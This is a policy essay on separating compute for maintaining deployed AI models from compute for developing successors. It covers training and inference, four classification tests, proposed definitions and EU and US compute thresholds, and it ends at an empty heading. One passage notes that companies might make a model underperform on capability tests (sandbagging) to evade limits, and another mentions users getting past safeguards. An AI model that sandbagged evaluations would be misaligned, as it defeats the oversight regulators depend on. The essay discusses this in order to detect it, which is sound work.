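# Separating the upkeep of deployed AI models from the development of their successors in compute accounting

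## Training, inference and why the same chips do both

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The companies that build these models use computing power, or "compute", in two broad ways. Training changes the weights so that the model performs better. Inference uses the weights, without changing them, to produce answers, code or images. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition on specialised chips in data centres.

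Several proposals to slow or regulate AI would restrict the compute used to make more capable models (development compute) while letting companies run, secure, monitor and repair the models that customers already use (maintenance compute). Making a modern model involves a great deal of inference as well as training, so the division between development and maintenance differs from the one between training and inference.

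### How a model is made and run

Pre-training, the first stage, begins with random weights and a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The model predicts the next token, and the program measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported pre-training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process any one token.

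Developers also train many models that nobody outside the company will use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in the industry, separates the final training run behind a released model from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. The experiments change weights too, but the company mainly keeps what it learns from them about setting up the final run.

A pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers then post-train it. V3's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights in much the same way as pre-training, but uses a much smaller set of chosen examples.

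Reinforcement learning matters more here because it includes inference as part of training. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, usually many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. During a rollout, the model's weights stay fixed and it produces one token after another, as it would for a customer. A grader (an answer key, a set of software tests, or another model) then scores the rollouts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats. A single rollout can run to thousands of tokens, so inference can use a large part of the compute in this cycle.

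Older accounts gave post-training a small share of development compute. A diagram of the model life cycle from LawAI, a legal research institute, assigns about 99% to pre-training and about 1% to later enhancement such as fine-tuning. With those proportions, a regulator could monitor only pre-training. Reinforcement learning has since grown. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) identifies reasoning that emerged from large-scale reinforcement learning as one of three main themes in DeepSeek's papers.

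Two further techniques mix inference with training. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many prompts, and the developer trains a "student", often a smaller and cheaper model, to reproduce the answers. Only the student's weights change. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in later training, such as practice problems with worked solutions. No weights change while the model writes it, and the training that uses it may happen months later in another building.

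The last stage is serving, in which the company copies the finished weights onto many machines that read each request and generate a reply token by token. The weights do not change during a conversation, although the company may keep the transcript and train on it later. Running a model for customers is called external inference. Companies also run models as coding agents for their own engineers, in evaluations, and to produce rollouts, which is called internal inference.

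Proof that no weights changed on a given set of chips would therefore not rule out their use in developing the next model. The chips could have been serving customers, but they could also have been generating rollouts, teacher answers or synthetic data for that model.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures speed. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per active weight per token, while training takes about six because it adds a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. For DeepSeek-V3, this rule gives 222 billion FLOP per training token. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 250 billion, and at that rate training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

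Chips never reach the peak speed that manufacturers quote, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a workload achieves. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at 35–50% for well-optimised workloads and as low as 10–20% for others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider range, from below 1% to around 90%, and distinguishes two ways to measure it. Model FLOP utilisation counts each necessary operation once, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts repeats. Repeats are common in training because recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory, so the same training run can have two different correct totals, depending on the measure.

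A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The industry usually bills by the chip-hour, which does not measure how hard the chip worked. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to equivalents of a common reference chip, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts by peak FLOP per second and warns that actual performance may vary.

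Suppose that a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and that it achieves 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A three-month training run on 100,000 chips takes 216 million chip-hours, more than eighty times the figure for pre-training DeepSeek-V3. A large developer could do this with a small part of its hardware. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 100,000 chips are about 6% of that.

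A regulator will often need to do the calculation in reverse, working out how many chip-hours a company's declared operations account for. Baker and colleagues divide the declared operations by the product of the chip's peak operations per hour and its utilisation. The result depends heavily on the utilisation assumed. If the regulator assumes 50% for the run above, the declaration accounts for only 173 million chip-hours, and 43 million appear to be missing although the company hid nothing. If the regulator assumes 40% and the company achieved 50%, the company can use 43 million chip-hours unobserved.

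### Why companies pool their hardware

Chips are in short supply, and companies have to order them long before they know what demand will be. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes compute as the scarcest resource in AI. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its IPO filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the filing, Anthropic also links recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and says that extra capacity at short notice typically costs more per unit.

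Under those conditions, keeping separate chips for customers and researchers would be wasteful. Customer traffic rises and falls and needs prompt replies, while many experiments can be delayed. With a shared pool, researchers can use whatever capacity is not needed for serving customers at a given hour.

In a text from early 2025, which appears in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek says that it uses all its nodes (groups of chips in one machine) for inference during the busy daytime hours and moves some to research and training at night. The chips are Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek also used to train V3, and they serve models at a numerical precision consistent with training. An inspector who counted the serving machines at midday would therefore learn little about how they were used at night.

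Transfers also happen in emergencies. When OpenAI released an image generator in March 2025, it gained a million users in under an hour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to borrow computing power from its research division and slow the release of new features, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. In a video that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later spoke of "very painful decisions" to move compute from research to deployment, but neither he nor Altman said how many chips moved.

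Switching chips from training to inference mostly involves software. An operator saves the state of the training job, stops it, loads the weights of the model that customers use (about 670 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per weight) and directs traffic to the machines. DeepSeek's daily cycle implies that this takes hours at most.

Chips can't always switch freely between training and inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips must finish each step at about the same time, and they need fast connections to exchange results. Tom's Hardware, citing a report from the investment firm Mirae Asset, says that Elon Musk's xAI moved its core training from Colossus 1, a data centre with several generations of chips, to the more uniform Colossus 2. The older site could still run models. Moving chips from training to inference is therefore likely to be easier than the reverse.

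Some new hardware is built specifically for inference. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would add 750 megawatts of low-latency systems from the chip maker Cerebras, a large addition to the roughly 1.9 gigawatts it reported for all its compute in 2025. In August its finance chief, Friar (2026), published the first test results for Jalapeño, the company's own inference chip, and wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that frontier training and high-volume inference place different demands on chips and networks. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on three families of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and matches the work to the hardware. If this specialisation continues, it may become easier to tell which chips could take part in a large pre-training run. It will help less in separating development from maintenance, because inference-only chips can still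 produce rollouts and synthetic data.

### Compute accounting and the regulator's problem

A regulator could stop all AI work in a data centre by cutting the power. Restricting development while existing services continue is harder, because both use the same pool of chips and the company can reallocate them from one hour to the next. The regulator therefore needs some account of how the compute was used.

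Two works that predate the present proposals recommended keeping such accounts, with the aim of good measurement and record-keeping. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many others, recommended high-precision measurement of compute so that outsiders could compare developers' claims about how much they had used. Two years later, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued for "compute accounting" standards modelled on financial accounting. Companies already logged their own usage, but without a common standard, nobody could compare records between companies or, in some cases, between divisions of the same company.

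Baker and colleagues gave the term the narrower meaning now used in work on verification. A verifier estimates how much compute a set of chips supplied and compares it with the total used for work that the owner has declared and the verifier has checked. Ideally the declared uses account for all the compute, but if they account for a high enough share, too little remains for a large secret project on those chips. The idea predates their paper, which appeared in July 2025. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) described data centres that keep a registry of chip activity and show that too few chip-hours are left for a violation, and they credited forthcoming work by Baker's group. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed a tamper-proof enclosure around each AI chip, with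 an added processor that could verify claims about the chip's use, such as that a model's training stayed below a given number of FLOP.

Baker and colleagues count compute because large collections of chips are harder to conceal than the alternatives they considered and have fewer other purposes. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are easy to hide. Their method is still coarse. They designed it for activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and smaller projects could disappear in the margin of error.

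"Compute accounting" also has another current meaning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, is about which activities should count toward a legal threshold set in compute or money. A company could follow such counting rules perfectly for one model without reporting anything about the rest of its chips.

A company might spend three weeks generating rollouts on 5,000 chips, then use the rollouts to update a deployed model so that it resists a new kind of attack. The update also makes the model somewhat better at programming. Someone has to interpret the accounting rule and decide whether this work is a repair or a step towards a successor. Someone also has to decide whether the total includes the rollouts or only the steps that changed the weights, and whether it includes compute from the model's original training. Finally, someone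 has to verify the count by checking whether the company did the work it declared and whether it used these or other chips for work it left out.

Better sensors and logs help with the checking, but they cannot show whether the update was a repair. Baker and colleagues leave that kind of question out of their study. They describe writing technical rules that achieve a policy's purpose as a critical open challenge.

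## What counts as maintaining a model and what counts as building the next one

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the text of a podcast episode for a general audience, plainly states the idea behind restricting only development. Companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. A report from IFP, an American think tank, recommends moving compute and staff from the riskiest work to inference, new applications and safety research if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough. It does not settle which research activities such a policy should cover.

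The simplest rule would let companies use compute only to serve customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes this as a stopgap, with any compute not used for external inference left idle. Taken literally, the rule would also prohibit repairs. The security update in the earlier example requires three weeks of rollouts on 5,000 chips, followed by training, and serves no customer while it runs. A rule that allows such repairs needs a test to distinguish them from work on a successor. A successor is a model intended to replace or exceed one in service, including a heavily updated version of it.

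### Four possible tests

A regulator could ask whether the work changes any model's weights. Two people who apply this test will nearly always get the same answer. The weights are a file of numbers, and a company can compute a short fingerprint of the file (a cryptographic hash) that will almost certainly change if even one number does. An inspector can compare the fingerprints from March and April to learn whether the deployed model has changed, without asking what anyone intended. Pre-training always changes weights, so the most recognisable kind of development would always count.

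However, much other development, such as generating rollouts for training, doesn't change the weights. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it. Generating rollouts therefore takes a quarter of the FLOP in the cycle if a developer trains on every token, and 77% if it trains on only one rollout in ten. Under the weights test, all of that generation would count as maintenance. The training would still count as development, but it might happen much later. The AI Futures Project lists this among the biggest pitfalls of its stopgap, because companies might generate data early and save it for later. The weights test also counts too much as development, including even a short fine-tuning run that teaches a model to refuse one new kind of harmful request.

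Capability is closer than weight changes to what a regulator wants to control. Under a capability test, work would count as development if the resulting system scored higher on an agreed set of tasks. Companies could change a model's weights as often as they liked and still count the work as maintenance, as long as the scores did not rise. The test would also cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as better tools, or software that lets a model attempt a problem a hundred times and keeps the best answer.

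Several measures are possible. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, ideally with some private benchmarks added to make it harder to game. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model has had only pre-training, so its perplexity would not reflect gains from later reinforcement learning or from tools.

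Whichever measure the regulator picks, the score comes too late to classify a particular job. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and generating a rollout does not change the scores of a company's models that day. If a three-month training run on 100,000 chips produced a model worse than the old one, none of those 216 million chip-hours would count as development, even though the company's researchers would use what they learned in the next attempt.

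Companies might also deliberately make a model underperform (sandbagging). The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of sandbagging. Its proposal uses capability scores to adjust, over time, how much compute companies must set aside for customers and safety research. Late information does much less harm when making these adjustments than it would when classifying individual jobs.

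Under an identity test, an update counts as maintenance if the model is still the same one afterward. This fits the way companies already sell models, under names and version numbers, and it would let a regulator review a model once and then allow repairs until it became a different model. Legal definitions of a modified model take a similar approach. But "the same" is hard to define. If it depends on the name, the company decides what counts as maintenance. Defining it by origin, so that every version built on the same pre-trained weights is one model, would make any amount of reinforcement learning on those weights maintenance.

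A regulator could instead count an update as maintenance if the new version is similar enough to the previous one, but small changes accumulate. A rule that allowed a 3% improvement with each monthly update would allow 43% over a year. Comparing every update with the version the regulator originally reviewed would prevent this, but that would in effect be a capability test. Similarity also doesn't help classify the compute used for rollouts or internal coding agents, because the model stays the same while its output is used to build the next one.

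Under a contribution test, work counts as development if it helps to build a successor, whether it produces weights, data, code or an experimental result. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) takes this approach in a scheme for companies to log, classify and publish their uses of compute. It counts as "capabilities" compute anything that has a positive effect on capabilities. Its central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference in service of any of these. Under this definition, a company gains nothing by shifting development from training to inference, and failed training runs also count.

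Almost everything an AI company does helps its next model a little. Subscriptions pay for research, and engineers learn from customers' complaints what to improve. The rule therefore has to ignore some contributions as too remote, and Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give. They think the exact wording matters little so long as companies cannot use internal compute labelled "non-capabilities" in ways that greatly improve capabilities. The contribution test also depends on later events, because when a model writes a text, neither the company nor the regulator may know whether anyone will train on it.

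### Weight updates set against contribution to a successor

In the table below, the rows correspond to the division between training and inference, and the columns to the division between maintenance and development.

| | Does not contribute to a successor | Contributes to a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change | Security and refusal fixes; modest knowledge refreshes; training a misuse classifier | Pre-training; experimental training runs; the training steps of reinforcement learning; training a student model to succeed one in service |
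| Weights do not change | Customer service; running a misuse classifier; coding agents that repair the service; efficiency work specific to serving | Rollouts; synthetic data and teacher answers; coding agents that work on training; efficiency work that also speeds up rollouts or training |

Some of these placements depend on details such as the amount of training involved. A knowledge refresh trains a model on recent text to cover events since its original training data ended. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so a refresh with 100 billion tokens would add less than 1%. A refresh with 5 trillion would add about a third, and would probably give the model much more than knowledge of recent events. A company can also keep a model current by connecting it to a search engine, which moves the same service to the lower row.

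A misuse classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests and replies and flags dangerous ones. Training it changes only its own weights and doesn't make the model that customers use more capable. The same classifier could also remove unwanted text from a successor's training data. That work would belong in the right-hand column, since Dean and Larsen include data filtering among their central examples.

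Work by internal coding agents can count as either maintenance or development, depending on the task, even when the model and the type of computation are the same. An agent is doing maintenance when it repairs the billing system and development when it rewrites the code that distributes a training run across thousands of chips.

Efficiency work is harder to assign to one category. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips is allowed to use 20,000 for development, and uses half of those to generate rollouts. Its engineers then find a way to generate text with half the compute, which they truthfully describe as a way to serve customers more cheaply. The 10,000 chips now produce as many rollouts as 20,000 would have before, and the company has stayed within its limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that human engineers would continue to improve efficiency even if companies had to devote all their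 compute to customers.

### Hard cases

Inference that serves a customer can also help build the next model, as when a company keeps a customer's debugging conversation and trains a new model on it four months later. Dean and Larsen would record whether customer inference feeds into training and count the part that does towards capabilities, even if the company trains only on a paraphrase. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data or any other data kept from serving customers. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, because otherwise another firm could generate rollouts as a paying customer and sell the graded results back.

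With a ban, the regulator can classify the compute on the day the customer uses it. If the company counts it later, it has to revise its March account when it selects training data in July. But a ban would get in the way of some repairs. Conversations in which users got past a model's safeguards are the obvious data for training the model to resist such attempts, and if the ban made an exception for that purpose, the regulator would again have to decide what counts as a repair.

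Repairs can improve a model well beyond the original fault, though some of the improvement is superficial. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which customers' software reaches a model) by a factor of a thousand. A model behind a more reliable interface may complete more tasks in a test without reasoning any better.

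The security update from the earlier example is harder to classify, because it also made the model better at programming. If the regulator classifies updates by the company's purpose, this one is a repair, and companies will have a reason to describe other training runs as repairs too. Classifying by effect makes it development, so a company close to its limit may put off fixing a security hole. The amount of compute offers some guidance. Three weeks on 5,000 chips comes to about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the figure for pre-training DeepSeek-V3, which seems like a lot for one repair. The company also still has the rollouts, and if its researchers reuse them to train the next model, the work has contributed to a successor, however the regulator classified the update.

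Most of this assumes that a model stays fixed between updates. Suppose instead that a company adjusts a model's weights every night using that day's conversations. Each conversation then both serves a customer and supplies training data. Under the weights test, the whole service would count as development, while under the identity test, no particular night would mark the start of a new model. The AI Futures Project's ban on training with customer data would rule out the product. The company could still store what it learned as written notes for the model to consult, which may improve performance without changing the weights. A milder rule would require the company to keep a frozen copy of the model as first reviewed and to test the current version against it at set intervals. That would limit the total drift but allow any improvement below the limit.

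A deployed model can do AI research without any change to its weights or version. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Much of that code may have nothing to do with training, and the company cautions that lines of code are an imperfect measure of productivity. But some of its examples directly concern model development. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic also tests how much each new Claude model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

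Under the contribution test, inference counts as development when Anthropic's own staff have a model write training code. If another AI company pays to use the same model for the same work, the inference is external, and Anthropic will record it as customer service. The AI Futures Project's alternative is to allow AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, which avoids counting this compute. Auditors would still have to examine a model's work and decide whether it was AI research, which the group thinks is feasible "with some iteration". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of AI research that AI performs and the allocation of compute as separate things to report. This is useful because a small amount of inference could direct a large amount of training.

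Safety research is the remaining hard case. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay on a personal website, argues that several lines of research have advanced safety and capabilities together. An Anthropic experiment illustrates how that could happen. The company gave Claude-based agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If a similar method did, it might help people supervise systems they can't check themselves and also help companies train stronger models where reliable answers are scarce.

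The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind, and doubts that a regulator could separate the parts, because the company knows so much more about the work. It proposes instead that a company devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. If the company did capabilities research with that share, it would use its own compute and its competitors would share the benefit. The group suggests starting at about 5%, a level at which little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and rising to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked. It acknowledges that companies may keep their best production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models they run.

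### Westover and Sheffield's definition

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) aim to provide a standard definition that a law or voluntary commitment could use to restrict the compute spent on improving AI. They published it in November on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, on the same date as Dean and Larsen's proposal. They thank Larsen for comments on drafts, so the agreement between the two proposals isn't independent support for either.

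The definition of capabilities activities is meant to meet three conditions. First, substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the restriction. Third, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps. For example, an auditor could classify a failed training run without deciding whether anyone had learned anything from it.

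Westover and Sheffield observe that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, meets all three conditions. Companies could not escape it by relabelling their work, and experts would have nothing to dispute. But a limit on capabilities activities would then limit all of a company's computing, including what it uses to serve customers. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and to give people outside the company access to the models. That access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

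The proposal leaves many types of work out of the capabilities total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the definition proves too difficult to apply, the proposal's fallback is to remove one or both of these exemptions, which would bring the definition closer to counting everything.

In classifying activities, Westover and Sheffield would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that need little computation as negligible, so it matters little how the definition classifies them. They do not claim that the definition measures whether a given activity will end up improving capabilities, because they consider the boundaries too fuzzy for that.

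These principles resolve some of the hard cases. If a company trains on customer conversations, the preference for false positives favours counting at least the conversations it uses. Under the same preference, nightly training on customer data would count as a capabilities activity, since the regulator cannot be confident that it only preserves existing abilities. A refusal fix that takes a few hundred chip-hours is too small for its classification to matter much. The security update, at 2.5 million chip-hours, is too large to ignore. A company would probably present it as safety work or product development, but an auditor who follows the stated preference should count it because it also made the model better at programming.

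Mixed safety research would often count for the same reason. Dean and Larsen similarly include work that benefits both safety and capabilities, but their wording varies. They define capabilities compute by "any" positive effect, yet they exempt research with "minimal" side benefits for capabilities and internal inference without "significant" ones. An auditor could therefore classify an experiment with a small but real capabilities benefit either way, depending on which phrase they applied.

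One objection is that wrongly counting maintenance as development penalises work that everyone wants done. A company has a reason to postpone security repairs if they use up its development allowance. With a limit above zero, the penalty is modest. A company with 100,000 chips and a 20% limit has 43.2 million chip-hours for development over 90 days, and even the very large security update would use about 6% of that. Under a complete pause the allowance is zero, so the same classification would prohibit the repair. A pause would therefore need a separate, limited compute allowance for repairs.

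The definition's exclusion of work that uses little compute is easier to challenge. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute on the supervision problem. Even at one dollar per chip-hour, that would buy 18,000 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the 216 million in the training run described earlier. If such small projects can produce useful ideas, a limit on large ones will miss part of what drives progress. A defender of the definition can point out that a promising idea usually needs larger experiments and then a training run before it improves a frontier model, both of which would count. The supervision result partly supports this reply, since the method worked in the small setting but did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

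The reply is weaker for improvements that engineers can use immediately, such as faster code for generating rollouts. Many light projects can also add up to a heavy programme, and a company could deliberately split a large job into small ones. The regulator would need to apply any exemption for light work to a company's total for each kind of activity, rather than to each job.

Auditors might also apply the exemptions inconsistently, because whether a project is "narrow" safety work may depend on plans that only the company's researchers know. Westover and Sheffield's fallback avoids this problem by removing the disputed category, but safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same limited compute, and protecting it from that competition was one of their reasons for a narrower definition. The AI Futures Project's publication rule might preserve more of that protection,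 provided that competitors could use the published work soon enough to cancel the company's head start.

### Where each test fails

The next table applies the four tests to the five hard cases.

| Case | Do weights change? | Does measured capability rise? | Is it still the same model? | Does the output feed a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer conversations later used for training | Fails: the original inference counts as maintenance | Fails: no score rises until a new model exists | Fails: the model serving customers stays the same | Works, but only once someone selects the training data |
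| Repair that raises general ability | Fails: even the smallest repair counts as development | Counts it as development, even if the gain was incidental | Fails if identity depends on name or origin: a repair of any size is maintenance | Unclear: depends on how far the update goes and on reuse of the data |
| Model updated every night from use | Fails: the whole service counts as development | Works only with a frozen copy for comparison | Fails: no clear point at which a new model begins | Fails to separate the two: each conversation serves a customer and trains the next version |
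| Deployed model doing AI research | Fails: counts as maintenance | Fails: no score rises until a new model exists | Fails: the model stays the same | Works if auditors can see the task |
| Safety research that improves capability | Fails: the answer depends on the method of the experiment | Fails until the company applies the result | Fails: the research need not alter a deployed model | Counts much safety research as development |

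The contribution test has the best record here, and when it fails it mostly counts too much, which is the kind of error Westover and Sheffield prefer. It is also the hardest to check, because an auditor has to see the content of tasks and track what happens to the data a model produces. The other tests can supply evidence for it. Matching fingerprints show that a company did not alter the model it was serving, and capability scores that keep rising through a year of declared maintenance would give a regulator reason to recheck how the company classified its work.

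Training and inference differ in what the chip is doing, but whether computation counts as development or maintenance depends on what people do with the result. Suppose a student asks a model to solve an equation, and on another machine the same model solves the same equation as a rollout. The two computations can be identical, token for token, but the company deletes the student's conversation, while a grader scores the rollout for use in training the next model.

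## Counting rules and thresholds: when an updated model becomes a new one

Existing laws take a simpler approach than any of these tests. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of operations takes on extra duties. This threshold determines which models the law covers, but not whether an updated version of a covered model is a new model. Legislators have given that second question much less attention.

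There is no common method for adding up a model's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on LawAI's website, points out that estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and all post-training. A developer that counted this way could run reinforcement learning for months without changing its model's official total.

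### The European Union's cumulative total

The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold by designating it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

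The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, the total operations counted towards one model across all its training stages. A recital to the Act describes this as computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The rule resembles the contribution test, but applies to one particular model rather than to whatever the company builds next.

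Providers also count data that they generate and throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The same reasoning would cover rollouts that a developer generates and then discards. However, the Commission lets providers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because providers may be unable to tell it from other public data
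- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations
- research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a teacher model for distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score rollouts.

The exclusions for research and teacher models could leave a lot of development compute uncounted. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10^27 FLOP, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company counts the student's training and the generation of the answers, but not the teacher's training. The student can therefore stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though training the teacher took 100 times that amount.

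Providers can estimate total compute from chip-hours or from the size of the model and its training data. Either way, the Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. It tells providers not to count compute used to recompute intermediate results to save memory, so a provider working from chip-hours would need to use model FLOP utilisation rather than hardware FLOP utilisation.

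For a company's own updates, the Commission uses a version of the identity test. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and any further development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP must therefore keep counting the compute it adds. DeepSeek-V3, with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, could receive another 6.3 × 10^24 before reaching the threshold.

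Defining a model by its origin does little harm under the AI Act, because providers must keep a model's documentation up to date and assess its risks continuously throughout its life. They can't escape these duties by calling a heavily retrained model an update. But if a law restricted work on successors, the same definition would let a company keep improving its existing base model without limit.

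### The one-third rule for other companies' changes

The European Commission takes a different approach when one company modifies another's model. The modifying company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

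The threshold is relative because the same additional data takes more compute to train on when the model is larger. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore treat changes to large models more strictly than equivalent changes to small ones. If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10^26, so a modifier that knows the original figure can use fifty times as much compute as one that doesn't before it becomes a provider.

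A model's capabilities can change substantially with much less than a third of its original training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on post-training, or about a quarter of what it spent on pre-training. If another company had turned the pre-trained model into R1, the one-third rule would not have made that company the provider of a new model, even though R1 could reason far better. The paper also cites a case in which extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised the accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion weights on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. These examples don't show that small updates usually have such large effects, because the first relies on an outside estimate for a single model and the second involves one narrow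 skill in a small model.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train would therefore become a frontier model after two updates of 10^25 each. Further updates to a model above the threshold don't change its status. However, the developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the law sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification.

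An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did set a numerical threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a distinct covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have been a "derivative" of the original. Because the threshold was fixed, it would have been a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models, falling from 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations to 6% for one trained with 5 × 10^26.

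New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations but required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. Under a separate rule for distillation, a student of a frontier model would itself count as a frontier model if the compute to produce it cost more than $5 million. This would have closed the gap that the European rules leave for teacher models, at least for students above that cost. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

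### Counting everything upstream

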